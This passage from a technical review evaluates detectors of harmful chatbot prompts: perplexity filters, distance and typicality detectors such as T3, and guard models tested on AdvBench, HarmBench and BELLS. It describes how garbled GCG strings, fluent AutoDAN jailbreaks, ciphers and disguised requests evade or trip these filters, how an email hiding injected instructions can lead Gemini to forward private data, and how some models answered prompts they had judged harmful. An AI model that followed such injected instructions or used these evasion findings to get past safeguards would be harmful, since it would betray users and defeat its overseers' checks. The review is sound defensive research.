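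A different scoring model can reverse the ranking. *Perplexed by Quality* (2022) trained a language model on harmful web text and used it to score harmful and harmless documents. The harmful documents had lower perplexity than the harmless ones. The best threshold achieved an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, of 78.40% with a small training set and 99.97% with a larger one. Because the model learns what harmful text looks like, it estimates the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which a one-class detector leaves out. Whole web documents also contain much more evidence than a one-sentence request.

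### Why comparisons need matched lengths

Perplexity depends on length as well as wording, because the start of a text is usually the hardest part to predict. Suppose a model gives the first word of every prompt a probability of 1 in 5,000 and each later word a probability of 1 in 20. A three-word prompt then has a perplexity of

$$(5000 \times 20 \times 20)^{1/3} \approx 126$$

A 30-word prompt has a perplexity of only 24, although its later words are no easier to predict. If a test set contains short harmless prompts and long harmful ones, or the reverse, length alone can produce a difference in perplexity, so a fair comparison uses prompts of similar length.

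In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) found that prompt length mattered a great deal. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of ordinary prompts and of about 1,400 harmful requests to which a program had added apparently random text. Such text can stop a chatbot from refusing. Nearly 90% of these garbled prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the garbled ones. Many of those ordinary prompts were very short, while the garbled prompts were longer because each contained a complete request plus the added text.

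They therefore trained a small classifier on two numbers, perplexity and length. On their test set it caught 355 of 359 garbled prompts and did better overall than the best threshold on perplexity alone. But it missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexities resembled those of regular text. Adding length solved the problem of short harmless prompts but could not help with fluent harmful ones.

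Averaging perplexity over a long prompt can hide a short garbled passage, so windowed perplexity filters score a few words at a time and use the highest score.

### A threshold set above the harmful requests

The most common recipe for a perplexity filter comes from Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They designed it to detect the same kind of garbled string that Alon and Kamfonas studied. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among AdvBench's harmful requests, scored without any added strings. The filter flags only prompts above that threshold, so it passes every plain request in AdvBench by design.

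They then tested the filter with five chatbots, each scoring the prompts itself. They used AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, for the harmless prompts. The table gives the share of each group that the filter flagged.

| Scoring model | Plain AdvBench requests | Requests with garbled strings | Harmless AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0% | 100% | 11.1% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 0% | 100% | 2.7% |
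| Guanaco | 0% | 100% | 5.7% |
| ChatGLM | 0% | 99% | 4.4% |
| MPT-Chat | 0% | 100% | 7.6% |

On average, the filter flagged 6.3% of the harmless prompts and none of the plain harmful ones, because the threshold was set at the highest perplexity among the 500 harmful prompts. If the harmless prompts had the same spread of perplexities, a random one would exceed that threshold only about 0.2% of the time (1 in 501). The measured rate is about 30 times that, so AlpacaEval evidently contains many more prompts with very high perplexity than AdvBench does. Part of the difference may come from prompt length, which the test did not match, and part from how uniform AdvBench is.

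Later papers used this method as a standard baseline. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applies it with GPT-2 and explains that the threshold "ensures that queries from Advbench do not trigger the detector". *HSF* (2024) gives the same explanation for a filter that scores prompts with Llama-2-7B-chat. *Large Language Models Are Involuntary Truth-Tellers* reports a threshold of 175.57 for another such filter.

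Xu and colleagues also measured how much the filter helped. They sent several kinds of harmful prompt to the chatbot Vicuna and counted the answers that did not contain a standard refusal phrase:

| Type of prompt | Answered without a filter | Answered with a perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled strings (GCG) | 100% | 0% |
| Fluent machine-written jailbreaks (AutoDAN) | 88% | 88% |
| Direct requests from AdvBench | 8% | 8% |
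| Direct requests from HEx-PHI | 17% | 15% |

The last row is the best test of direct requests because HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, was not used to choose the threshold. The filter worked perfectly against garbled strings, but it reduced the share of HEx-PHI requests answered by only two percentage points, or about seven requests.

The threshold makes sense for its intended purpose. Vicuna already refused 92% of the plain AdvBench requests, and the garbled strings made it comply. By placing the threshold above the plain requests, Jain and colleagues could show that the filter was reacting to the strings and not to the requests. They also considered the filter too imprecise to use alone, since rejecting about one harmless query in ten would be "untenable". They suggested sending high-perplexity prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

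Alon and Kamfonas also distinguished garbled text from harmful text. Their data included harmful requests followed by a repetitive placeholder, which the attack program starts with when it searches for a working string. These had perplexities below 18. When the classifier let ten of them through in the final test, they counted all ten as correct decisions because they did not consider these requests real attacks. That is reasonable for a detector of garbled strings, but for a harmfulness classifier all ten would have been mistakes.

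Lowering the threshold would not make this a useful filter for direct requests. Where harmful and harmless prompts have similar perplexities, as in the JailbreakBench comparison, a threshold low enough to catch half of the harmful prompts would also flag roughly half of the harmless ones.

### Google's test with Gemini

Google DeepMind tested a perplexity filter on a different threat in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. When Gemini reads someone's email to summarise it, one of the messages may contain instructions hidden by an attacker, for example to forward private information. The researchers scored emails with and without such instructions. Some of the attacks were unreadable strings of word fragments, and others were ordinary sentences.

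The filter detected 75% of unreadable attacks with Gemini 1.5 Flash without flagging any harmless emails, and 68% with the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro at a false positive rate of 1%. It detected 90% of the unreadable attacks that an attacker had developed on another Google model, Gemma 2, and then used against Gemini 1.5 Pro. Scoring 20 tokens at a time gave the best balance in the team's data, detecting 81% with no false positives and 90.5% at a false positive rate of 1%. The filter performed poorly against readable attacks, as the team had expected.

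Those false positive rates apply only to email. The team warned that a single threshold or window size may not suit every topic. A threshold that flags 1% of harmless emails could flag a much larger share of a programmer's questions, which often contain code and web addresses.

A classifier in the same study detected most attacks but also flagged 31.1% of harmless emails with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 82.1% with Flash. The team thought this was because the supposedly harmless emails were spam, which resembled the policy violations the classifier had learned to recognise. The classifier's threshold was not tuned to a chosen false positive rate, so it can't be compared fairly with the perplexity filter, but the two kinds of filter are likely to raise false alarms about different texts.

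### What harmless prompts look like

Besides code and equations, chatbots receive harmless messages such as error logs full of file names and times, or one-word replies with a typo. Alon and Kamfonas found the highest perplexities among ordinary prompts in messages like these. Single words and short phrases scored high, especially when they included code, mathematics, unusual symbols, spelling mistakes or non-English words.

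Alon and Kamfonas's collection probably contained fewer of these than real traffic does. Of its almost 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources, only 6,994 (4%) came from people's conversations with GPT-4. Another 10,000 were instructions about code, and most of the rest came from datasets of questions and instructions that researchers had compiled for training or testing. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledged that data covering the full range of real conversations would have been better.

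Filters based on GPT-2, which was trained mostly on English, have particular difficulty with other languages. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to recognise machine-written text, reports that GPT-2 gives weaker and less stable probability estimates for those languages. Replacing the broader model GPT-Neo with GPT-2 made the detector worse, particularly on multilingual text. A Swahili recipe request may therefore score high mainly because the scoring model saw little Swahili in training. A model trained on more languages would reduce the problem for Swahili, but requests in languages with very little written text might still set off the filter.

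Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* that a perplexity filter blocked text encoded in two simple ciphers, whether or not its content was harmful.

Public logs are a more realistic record of what people type. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) uses two of the largest, with 1,000,000 conversations from LMSYS and 990,372 from WildChat. Logs like these seem a natural reference set because they include the typing errors, pasted text and role-play that tidier collections lack. A filter whose reference set includes a wide range of unusual but harmless prompts should raise fewer false alarms about them.

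But some real conversations are harmful. *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the second log, reports that an automatic moderation tool found more toxic content there than in five other collections of chatbot conversations and instructions. Many of the jailbreaks in WildChat were exact copies of prompts people shared online, and one appeared 408 times.

Such copies can make a jailbreak score as ordinary. A long role-play script may be unusual as English prose, but if the reference set contains hundreds of copies of it, a detector that looks for near neighbours would give the 409th copy a very low anomaly score. The builders could remove harmful conversations from the log first, but they would need some way to recognise harm.

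### Where the harmful test requests come from

The harmful prompts in these measurements may also differ from what people really ask. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced AdvBench, reports that its authors wrote 50 harmful instructions by hand, then repeatedly showed five examples to a version of Vicuna without safety training and asked for ten new ones. Since AdvBench has about 500 instructions, a language model must have written most of them.

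A language model wrote the AdvBench requests, which could make them look more ordinary than real misuse. Language models tend to choose probable words and rarely misspell them, so other language models can often predict their text easily. Showing the model only a few examples at a time may also have produced many requests with the same phrasing, such as the opening "Write a social media post that". For 500 requests from real people, the maximum might be considerably higher than 175.57.

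Other test sets also have limits. HEx-PHI contains 30 requests in each of 11 categories, so it gives rare and common kinds of misuse equal weight. JailbreakBench has only 100 requests, so each one changes measured recall by one percentage point. *The AI Safety Illusion*, an essay about the AdvBench and HarmBench test sets, questions whether high refusal rates on such datasets are good evidence that a model is safe.

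A better measurement would compare harmful and harmless requests from the same group of users, matched for language and length. If real harmful requests contain more slang and typos than those in AdvBench, a perplexity filter might catch more of them. But it would also flag harmless requests with the same slang and typos, so higher recall would not by itself mean that the filter was better at recognising harm.

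## Experiments with detectors that have seen only harmless prompts

### An early test at Anthropic

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried using a distance score to reject harmful requests to the assistant they describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They had two large collections of conversations. In one, paid workers asked the assistant for help with questions, documents and plans. In the other, workers tried to provoke harmful answers, for example by asking for help planning a bank robbery. The researchers fitted the score to activations from the helpfulness prompts alone, then tested how well it separated new helpfulness prompts from harmful ones.

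Their best results came from a variant of Mahalanobis distance, which beat the standard version at every layer of every model they tested. It subtracts a second distance that ignores correlations between dimensions:

$$\text{score}(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu) - (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

Here $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ keeps each dimension's variance and sets the rest of the covariance matrix to zero. The score is high when a prompt breaks the reference set's usual correlations. Suppose two dimensions each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The average score in the reference set is 0. A prompt at (2, 2) is fairly far from the average in both dimensions but follows the pattern, so it scores 4.2 − 8 = −3.8. A prompt at (1, −1) is closer to the average in each dimension but breaks the pattern,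 so it scores 20 − 2 = 18.

Larger models gave better results, and their middle layers worked best. The highest AUROC, about 0.85, came from a model with 52 billion parameters. At that level, a harmful prompt scores lower than a harmless one in about 15 of every 100 pairs.

Bai and colleagues then gave the detector ten harmful examples. They called this outlier exposure, but they were training a probe, a linear classifier on the model's activations. They used all the helpfulness prompts in the training set and copied the ten harmful examples until the two groups were the same size.

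| Model | Harmful examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 52 billion parameters | 0 | about 0.85 |
| 52 billion parameters | 10 | 0.94 |
| 13 million parameters | 10 | 0.86 |

Ten labels therefore improved detection in the smallest model as much as a 4,000-fold increase in size did without labels. In the largest model, they cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from about 15% to 6%. The model was the same in the first two rows, so its activations already contained the information needed to reach 0.94. The distance score could not make full use of that information because it combines every direction in which prompts vary. A larger model may represent harm more clearly, but a few labels help a detector find the directions that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

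Neither figure measures the detection of harm alone. People who are trying to trip up an assistant may write differently from people who want help with a document, and both the distance score and the probe could detect that difference. The ten examples also came from the same collection as the harmful test prompts, so the experiment does not show how well a detector given ten examples would recognize a new kind of harm, where one-class detectors should have an advantage.

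Bai and colleagues presented lower accuracy on harmful prompts as a tradeoff for a method that can reject any prompt unlike the helpfulness data. They suggested that the method might also suit assistants with a narrow purpose, such as a programming assistant that should answer only programming questions. The developer of such an assistant wants to detect unfamiliar prompts.

### How Trust The Typical scores a prompt

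Ganguly and colleagues argue that a good enough description of safe prompts makes harmful examples unnecessary. Their detector, T3, adapts a method from *FORTE* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) for finding unfamiliar and computer-generated images. T3 is much more elaborate than a detector that measures a single distance from an average.

T3 first passes each prompt through three text encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2. These networks turn a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. T3 then scales all the vectors to the same length, so that only their direction matters.

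It then examines the prompt's neighbours. Around any prompt one can draw a ball just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour, where $k$ is a small number such as 5. The ball is small where prompts are crowded together and large where they are sparse. T3 uses such balls to compute four measures for each encoder:

| Measure | Value for a new prompt | Neighbours that set the size of the ball |
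|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt lies inside the ball of any reference prompt, otherwise 0 | Other reference prompts |
| Density | Number of reference prompts whose balls contain the new prompt, divided by $k$ times the size of the reference set | Other reference prompts |
| Neighbour recall (simply "recall" in the paper) | Share of reference prompts that lie inside the new prompt's own ball | Other prompts in the test batch |
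| Coverage | 1 if any reference prompt lies inside the new prompt's own ball, otherwise 0 | Other prompts in the test batch |

T3 computes four measures with each of three encoders, which gives 12 numbers per prompt. To learn which values are normal, it splits the reference set in half and compares one half with the other. It then fits a density model to the results, either a Gaussian mixture (several overlapping bell curves) or a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of the data. A prompt with an unusual combination of the 12 numbers gets a high anomaly score.

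For most of the tests, the reference set contained about 40,000 prompts. The paper's main text lists three sources, Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant, which are collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. The appendix lists a fourth, hh-rlhf, from Anthropic's assistant project. The detector used no prompts labelled harmful.

Ganguly and colleagues claim that T3 reduces false positive rates by up to 40 times compared with specialised safety models. They also say it works on specialised subjects and in more than 14 languages without retraining, and needs few examples. With 1,000 safe prompts, its AUROC was already about 0.9.

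### Results on comments and on requests

The harmful texts in some benchmarks are toxic comments, tweets or fragments of web pages, while in others they are requests to a chatbot. The table gives the AUROC for both versions of T3, for plain Mahalanobis distance and for the best model trained to recognise harm. The last column gives the highest score among several guard models and two commercial moderation services, so it somewhat overstates how well trained models perform.

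| Benchmark | T3, Gaussian mixture | T3, one-class SVM | Mahalanobis distance | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Comments, posts and web text** | | | | |
| Civil Comments | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Davidson | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| HASOC | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| HatEval | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| OffensEval | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
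| **Requests and chatbot prompts** | | | | |
| AdvBench | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| HarmBench | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| XSTest | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.84 |

T3 did very well on toxic comments and on AdvBench, but much worse on most of the other requests. On four of the six request benchmarks, a trained model beat both versions of T3. The lowest scores were on XSTest, whose harmful requests closely resemble harmless ones.

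In the second group, AdvBench, HarmBench and MaliciousInstruct consist mainly of direct requests, although Ganguly and colleagues present the group as adversarial and jailbreaking attacks. The JailbreakBench row may include disguised requests, because its error rates are consistent with a test of 293 prompts and the benchmark has only 100 plain requests.

The paper also reports FPR@95, which it defines as the share of safe prompts flagged when a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones. However, its figures appear to give the share of harmful prompts missed when the filter's threshold flags 5% of the safe ones. In one test with 46 harmful and 250 safe prompts, the figure is 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. In the AdvBench results, every figure corresponds to a whole number out of 520, which is the number of harmful requests, not the number of safe test prompts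 (15,000).

On this reading, at a false positive rate of 5%, T3 misses 2% to 21% of toxic comments and about 16% or 17% of AdvBench requests, depending on the version. It misses 59% to 67% of HarmBench, 59% to 68% of MaliciousInstruct and 81% to 88% of XSTest. Trained models are also far from reliable on these tests. A logit-based version of Llama Guard, which uses the model's confidence instead of its yes-or-no verdict, misses only 36% of HarmBench but 75% of AdvBench.

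Some of the paper's comparisons favour T3. The paper claims a 37-fold improvement on OffensEval by comparing T3's 2.0% with 75.2% for the guard model DuoGuard. Google's Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, has 51.7% in the same table. Measured against that, the improvement would be about 26-fold, which is still large.

T3's accuracy also varies with the encoder, and larger encoders did not improve it. On Civil Comments, the Gaussian mixture version had an AUROC of 0.92 in the main test, but only 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter encoder and 0.75 with an 8-billion-parameter encoder. Even with the larger encoders, T3 still beat most of the older distance methods.

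### Direct requests that look more normal than safe prompts

Mahalanobis distance got an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench, so when a harmful request was paired with a safe prompt, the harmful one looked more normal 73% of the time. On MaliciousInstruct, this happened 78% of the time. Other methods had the same problem. A Gaussian mixture fitted directly to the encoder's output scored 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.23 on MaliciousInstruct, and a nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.42 and 0.38.

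These methods worked to some extent on the six sets of toxic comments, posts and web text, where Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.62 and 0.73 and nearest-neighbour distance between 0.77 and 0.84. Ganguly and colleagues could apply both distances directly to the text encodings, without the changes that might have weakened several other methods taken from image recognition, so adaptation does not explain the low scores.

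A likely explanation is that plain requests are less varied than the safe prompts. The safe collections cover many subjects and formats, while a set of direct requests may consist mostly of short instructions with similar openings. Even a small difference in variety matters when there are many dimensions, and the encoder used for these tests has 1,024. Suppose that safe prompts follow a bell curve in each dimension, as in the earlier worked example, and that harmful requests have the same average but 5% less variance. The average squared distance is then 1,024 for safe prompts and about 973 for harmful ones. The standard deviations are about 45 and 43, so the AUROC is about 0.21. The lower variance alone would make the harmful requests look more normal than the safe prompts.

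Reversing the score, so that it flags the most typical prompts, would raise the Mahalanobis AUROC to 0.73 on AdvBench, 0.78 on MaliciousInstruct and 0.77 on XSTest, where it would beat both versions of T3. But the reversed score would reach at most 0.38 on toxic comments, and it would flag the most ordinary harmless requests first. Without examples of harm, a developer would not know whether to reverse it.

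The results are much lower than the 0.85 that Bai and colleagues obtained. Even relative Mahalanobis distance, the method that inspired their variant, scored only 0.36 on AdvBench and 0.39 on MaliciousInstruct. The two studies are hard to compare, since Bai and colleagues used the activations of a chat model almost a hundred times larger than the encoder, and their harmful prompts came from people trying to provoke the assistant. The AUROC for the same kind of score can therefore change from good to worse than guessing when the model, the reference set and the test prompts change.

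### Harm or kind of text?

T3's high scores on toxic comments may come from detecting toxicity or from detecting the difference between comments and instructions. In these tests, the safe examples all came from collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, while the harmful examples were comments, social media posts and web text. A detector that recognised comments and ignored their content could score equally well. Adding harmless comments from the same websites would distinguish between the two explanations, but these tests included none.

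One small demonstration gives a reason to suspect that the kind of text affects these scores. Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.944. Their conference poster describes the safe texts as coming from Alpaca alone. With the mixed reference set, the same kind of score reached only 0.62 to 0.73 on the toxicity benchmarks. The toxic test texts were not identical, so the comparison is rough. But adding other sources to the safe set does not make toxic comments milder, and it could easily make them look less unfamiliar.

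Results on specialised subjects also leave open whether the detectors recognise harm or only unfamiliar subjects. T3's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.998 on harmful prompts about code, cybersecurity, education, human resources and social media. The older Gaussian mixture, which had scored far below chance on AdvBench requests, reached 0.85 on code, probably because code itself looked unusual, but only 0.63 on education and social media. Ganguly and colleagues interpret T3's results as evidence that harm leaves a consistent trace across subjects. To support that, they would also need to test harmless prompts about the same subjects, because a detector that treats every question about workplace policy as unfamiliar would score just as well on the harmful ones.

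The language tests have the same gap. On RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity benchmark, T3 had an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.98 in each of 14 languages. English was no easier, so unfamiliar language alone cannot explain the high scores. But the benchmark test compared the harmful texts in each language with safe prompts from a separate general collection, and the AUROC does not measure how often T3 would flag harmless requests in Japanese or Hindi, such as a request for a recipe.

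The best evidence that T3 can respond to harm comes from OR-Bench, which tests whether filters reject harmless requests that sound risky. Ganguly and colleagues replaced the general reference set with 3,500 of the benchmark's own safe prompts, then compared 1,500 other safe prompts with 600 toxic ones. Both groups were requests from the same benchmark, so the difference between comments and instructions cannot explain the result.

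| Filter | AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmful prompts missed at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| T3, one-class SVM | 0.93 | 25% |
| DuoGuard | 0.93 | 44% |
| T3, Gaussian mixture | 0.91 | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.89 | 15% |
| Nearest-neighbour method (CIDER) | 0.79 | 71% |
| Older Gaussian mixture | 0.75 | 69% |

T3 did about as well as models trained on labelled harm. The older Gaussian mixture also improved, from 0.27 on AdvBench to 0.75 here. This supports the paper's argument that an anomaly detector needs a carefully chosen reference set. If the set contains thousands of harmless prompts that sound risky, sounding risky no longer makes a prompt unusual, and distance can measure something closer to harm.

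Choosing those 3,500 prompts took knowledge of harm, however, because somebody had to decide that they were safe even though they sounded dangerous. People who label data for a classifier make the same judgement. Collecting ordinary chatbot traffic would not automatically produce such a set. The test also does not show how T3 would treat harmless prompts that sound risky if it used the general reference set.

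Ganguly and colleagues placed a language model's safety analysis in front of each prompt to add information about harm more directly. This reduced the AUROC on OR-Bench from 0.93 to 0.86 for the SVM version and from 0.91 to 0.86 for the Gaussian mixture. They suspect that the added labels moved borderline safe prompts closer to the harmful ones.

WildGuardMix, the dataset that accompanies WildGuard, includes harmless prompts in jailbreak-style wording, so it would have been ideal for separating unusual wording from harm. But Ganguly and colleagues counted a prompt as harmful if it was labeled harmful or used adversarial wording, so even a harmless request in an elaborate role-play counted as harmful. The safe half of the test came from the general instruction collections.

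This choice can penalise a good harmfulness classifier. Among WildGuard's synthetic prompts without paired responses, 34% of the prompts that are harmful or adversarial in style are harmless. If the same were true of the whole test, a perfect classifier that gave every harmful prompt one score and every harmless prompt a lower one would have an AUROC of only about 0.83. T3 scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on the two parts of the dataset, and the guard model PolyGuard scored 0.78 and 0.87. T3's lead shows that it is good at detecting prompts that are harmful or strangely worded, but not how well it distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones that are strangely worded.

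Another test, though small, supports Ganguly and colleagues more directly. It used 46 jailbreaks that present harmful requests as students' questions, which should make them look ordinary. T3, fitted to human-written Dolly prompts, reached an AUROC of 0.98 and missed only 2 of the 46 at a 5% false positive rate. The authors believe that the way these prompts express harmful intent makes them atypical. Since a single rewriting method produced all 46, T3 may instead have detected that method's style. Testing T3 on harmless questions written in the same style would help distinguish between these explanations.

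The safe and harmful texts were most alike in Anthropic's hh-rlhf data, in which people compared two responses to the same conversation. Ganguly and colleagues used the preferred responses as the safe set and the rejected ones as harmful. No method did significantly better than chance, including T3 and trained guard models. The paper attributes this to toxic language in the preferred responses and to the small differences within each pair. Small differences between safe and harmful text also make direct requests hard to detect.

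The paper describes a similar limit for its own method. Typicality should work when safe and harmful texts occupy separate regions, and should fail when they overlap. The paper proposes sending cases near the boundary to a model that can reason about intent.

### What the test batch gives away

T3 also uses information from the other prompts in the test batch, which most one-class detectors don't. To compute neighbour recall and coverage, it draws a ball around each new prompt, and the other prompts in the batch determine the ball's size. If a batch contains hundreds of similar harmful requests, each has close neighbours and therefore a small ball with few or no safe reference prompts inside, so it looks anomalous. In a batch of varied everyday prompts, the same request could have a much larger ball containing many reference prompts.

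The mathematics in the paper's appendix makes this precise. For a prompt $y$ in a large batch of $n$ harmful prompts, the expected neighbour recall is approximately

$$\frac{k}{n} \times \frac{p(y \mid \text{harmless})}{p(y \mid \text{harmful})} = \frac{k}{n\,\Lambda(y)}$$

where $\Lambda(y)$ is the likelihood ratio that gives the best possible ranking. A one-class detector should have no way to estimate the harmful half of that ratio. Here the test batch supplies it, even though nobody has labelled the prompts.

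How much this helps depends on the rest of the batch. Suppose $k$ is 5 and the batch is as large as the reference set, so the ball around an ordinary prompt contains about five reference prompts. Suppose also that a harmful request has a likelihood ratio of 100, meaning that prompts like it are 100 times as common among harmful prompts as among harmless ones.

| Test batch | Reference prompts expected inside the request's ball |
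|---|---|
| Harmful prompts only | 0.05 |
| 520 harmful prompts and 15,000 harmless ones | 1.2 |
| 1 harmful prompt for every 1,000 in total | 4.5 |

In the first two batches, the harmful request stands out. In the last batch, its expected number is almost the same as an ordinary prompt's, and chance alone typically changes that number by about 3. Real services may receive few harmful requests of any one kind, so they could be much more like the last row than the first.

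*FORTE* treats its test data as a possible mixture of normal and foreign points in unknown proportions, and the poster by Ganguly and colleagues also describes scoring a mixture. Mixing in safe prompts weakens the effect, but a detector can still pick out a benchmark with hundreds of similar requests, as the second row shows. This might help explain why T3 did so much better on AdvBench than on other direct requests. AdvBench is larger than HarmBench or MaliciousInstruct, and its mostly machine-written requests are probably unusually alike.

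Ganguly and colleagues ran an ablation that removed some of the measures, and it shows how much the batch can matter. They used four benchmarks, including OffensEval, RealToxicityPrompts and XSafety, a multilingual set of unsafe prompts.

| Measures used | AUROC | Harmful texts missed at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.997 to 0.9998 | 0.1% to 1.6% |
| Neighbour recall and coverage, which use the batch | 0.985 to 0.999 | 0.1% to 3.9% |
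| Precision and density, which use only the reference set | 0.949 to 0.967 | 21% to 35% |

The two measures that ignore the batch still ranked these texts well, so the batch cannot explain all of T3's success. But without the other two, neighbour recall and coverage, T3 missed at least 13 times as many harmful texts on every benchmark. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the four measures capture different kinds of anomaly and that a detector needs them all. The results are equally consistent with neighbour recall and coverage using information about the harmful texts as a group. The ablation did not include AdvBench, HarmBench or MaliciousInstruct, so it does not show how T3 would rank direct requests without using the batch.

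*Typicality-based point OOD detection with contrastive learning* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2024) describes typicality methods as effective for groups of outliers but ineffective for single ones, and proposes a modified method for single points. These methods flag data when a statistic departs from its typical value, so they are not identical to T3. But a filter that screens one person's request at a time has the same difficulty.

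Batch size also affects the scores of ordinary prompts. Ganguly and colleagues prove that when every prompt in a batch is safe, the expected neighbour recall is $k/n$. With $k$ equal to 5, that is about 16% in a batch of 32 prompts and 0.03% in a batch of 15,000. A density model fitted at one batch size could therefore misjudge ordinary prompts at another unless its designers corrected for the difference. Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 inside a running language model with batches of 32 and found that it added between 1.5% and 6% to the running time, but they measured only speed in that test. They could measure accuracy under realistic conditions by placing one harmful request at a time in a batch of ordinary traffic and checking whether T3 still flagged it.

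## Controlled tests of trained classifiers: do they respond to harm or to wording?

Unlike a detector fitted only to harmless prompts, a classifier trained on labelled examples can learn which unusual features go with harm. But it can also use any other difference between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. If the harmful examples are all short commands and the harmless ones are all polite questions, a classifier that only recognises short commands will label them all correctly. Testing it on more prompts from the same sources will not reveal the problem. To find out what a classifier has learned, researchers have to vary harm and wording separately.

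### Harm and disguise on separate axes

To build the benchmark in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) started with 990 plain prompts, of which 330 were benign, 330 borderline and 330 harmful. "Have you heard of the term schadenfreude?" is benign, asking where to get Photoshop for free is borderline, and asking about secretly tracking someone's location is harmful. The harmful prompts cover 11 categories, such as fraud, privacy and physical harm, with 30 prompts in each. They then produced more than 5,000 disguised versions of the plain prompts.

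They tested five specialised filters: Lakera Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo, Meta's Prompt Guard, ProtectAI's LLM Guard and WhyLabs' LangKit. They also gave six general language models a short instruction to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was benign, without examples or a definition of harm. They tested one guard model, Meta's Llama Guard 4, only on the plain harmful prompts.

The headings of the two detection columns in the paper's summary table appear to be swapped, because the figures under "adversarial" match the separate results for plain prompts in each category. In the table here, the first column of figures averages those category results, and the second gives the results for disguised prompts, taken from the summary table's other column.

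| System | Plain harmful prompts caught | Disguised harmful prompts caught | Plain benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General language models** | | | |
| Mistral Large | 86% | 64% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 87% | 1.5% |
| Grok 2 | 83% | 89% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83% | 83% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 90% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75% | 61% | 0.7% |
| **Specialised filters** | | | |
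| NeMo | 86% | 80% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 67% | 78% | 10.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 63% | not tested | not tested |
| LangKit | 23% | 55% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard | 5% | 55% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard | 0.6% | 80% | 0.0% |

LLM Guard caught 80% of the disguised harmful prompts but only two of the plain ones. Prompt Guard showed the same pattern less strongly. Mariaccia and colleagues also report that both filters raised many false alarms and distinguished poorly between harmful and harmless content, especially when it was disguised. Since the filters flagged almost no plain benign prompts, the false alarms must have come mainly from disguised benign prompts. Both filters therefore detected disguise much better than harm.

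This is partly because the developers of both products focused on jailbreaks. Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a filter against misuse has to handle direct requests as well as jailbreaks. Their overall score can hide the weakness because half of it depends on not flagging benign prompts. LLM Guard scored 0.70 out of 1 despite missing nearly every direct request, and a filter that never flagged anything would score 0.5.

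Every system that caught more than 70% of the plain harmful prompts relied on a general language model. NeMo, the only specialised filter to pass 70%, gives OpenAI's GPT-3.5 detailed instructions. The general models did badly in one category, expert advice. GPT-4 caught 30% of those prompts and DeepSeek V3 only 3%, compared with 43% for Lakera Guard and 47% for Llama Guard 4. This may reflect disagreement about which requests for advice are harmful.

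GPT-4 may have had an advantage because the researchers used it for the first round of labelling, although two human experts reviewed the borderline and harmful prompts. The benign prompts, which include questions about schadenfreude, also seem easy, so GPT-4's false positive rate of 1.5% (five of 330 prompts) doesn't measure how often it would flag a harmless question that sounds dangerous. The main tests date from January and February 2025, so all of these models are now old. A 2026 successor, *BELLS-O*, covers 28 systems from 17 providers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and measures cost and speed as well as detection.

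Models sometimes answered prompts that they had recognised as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had classified as harmful when asked, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A chatbot can therefore recognise more harmful prompts than it refuses, and a filter may be able to use that ability by prompting the model to classify a request directly.

### Training data with all four kinds of prompt

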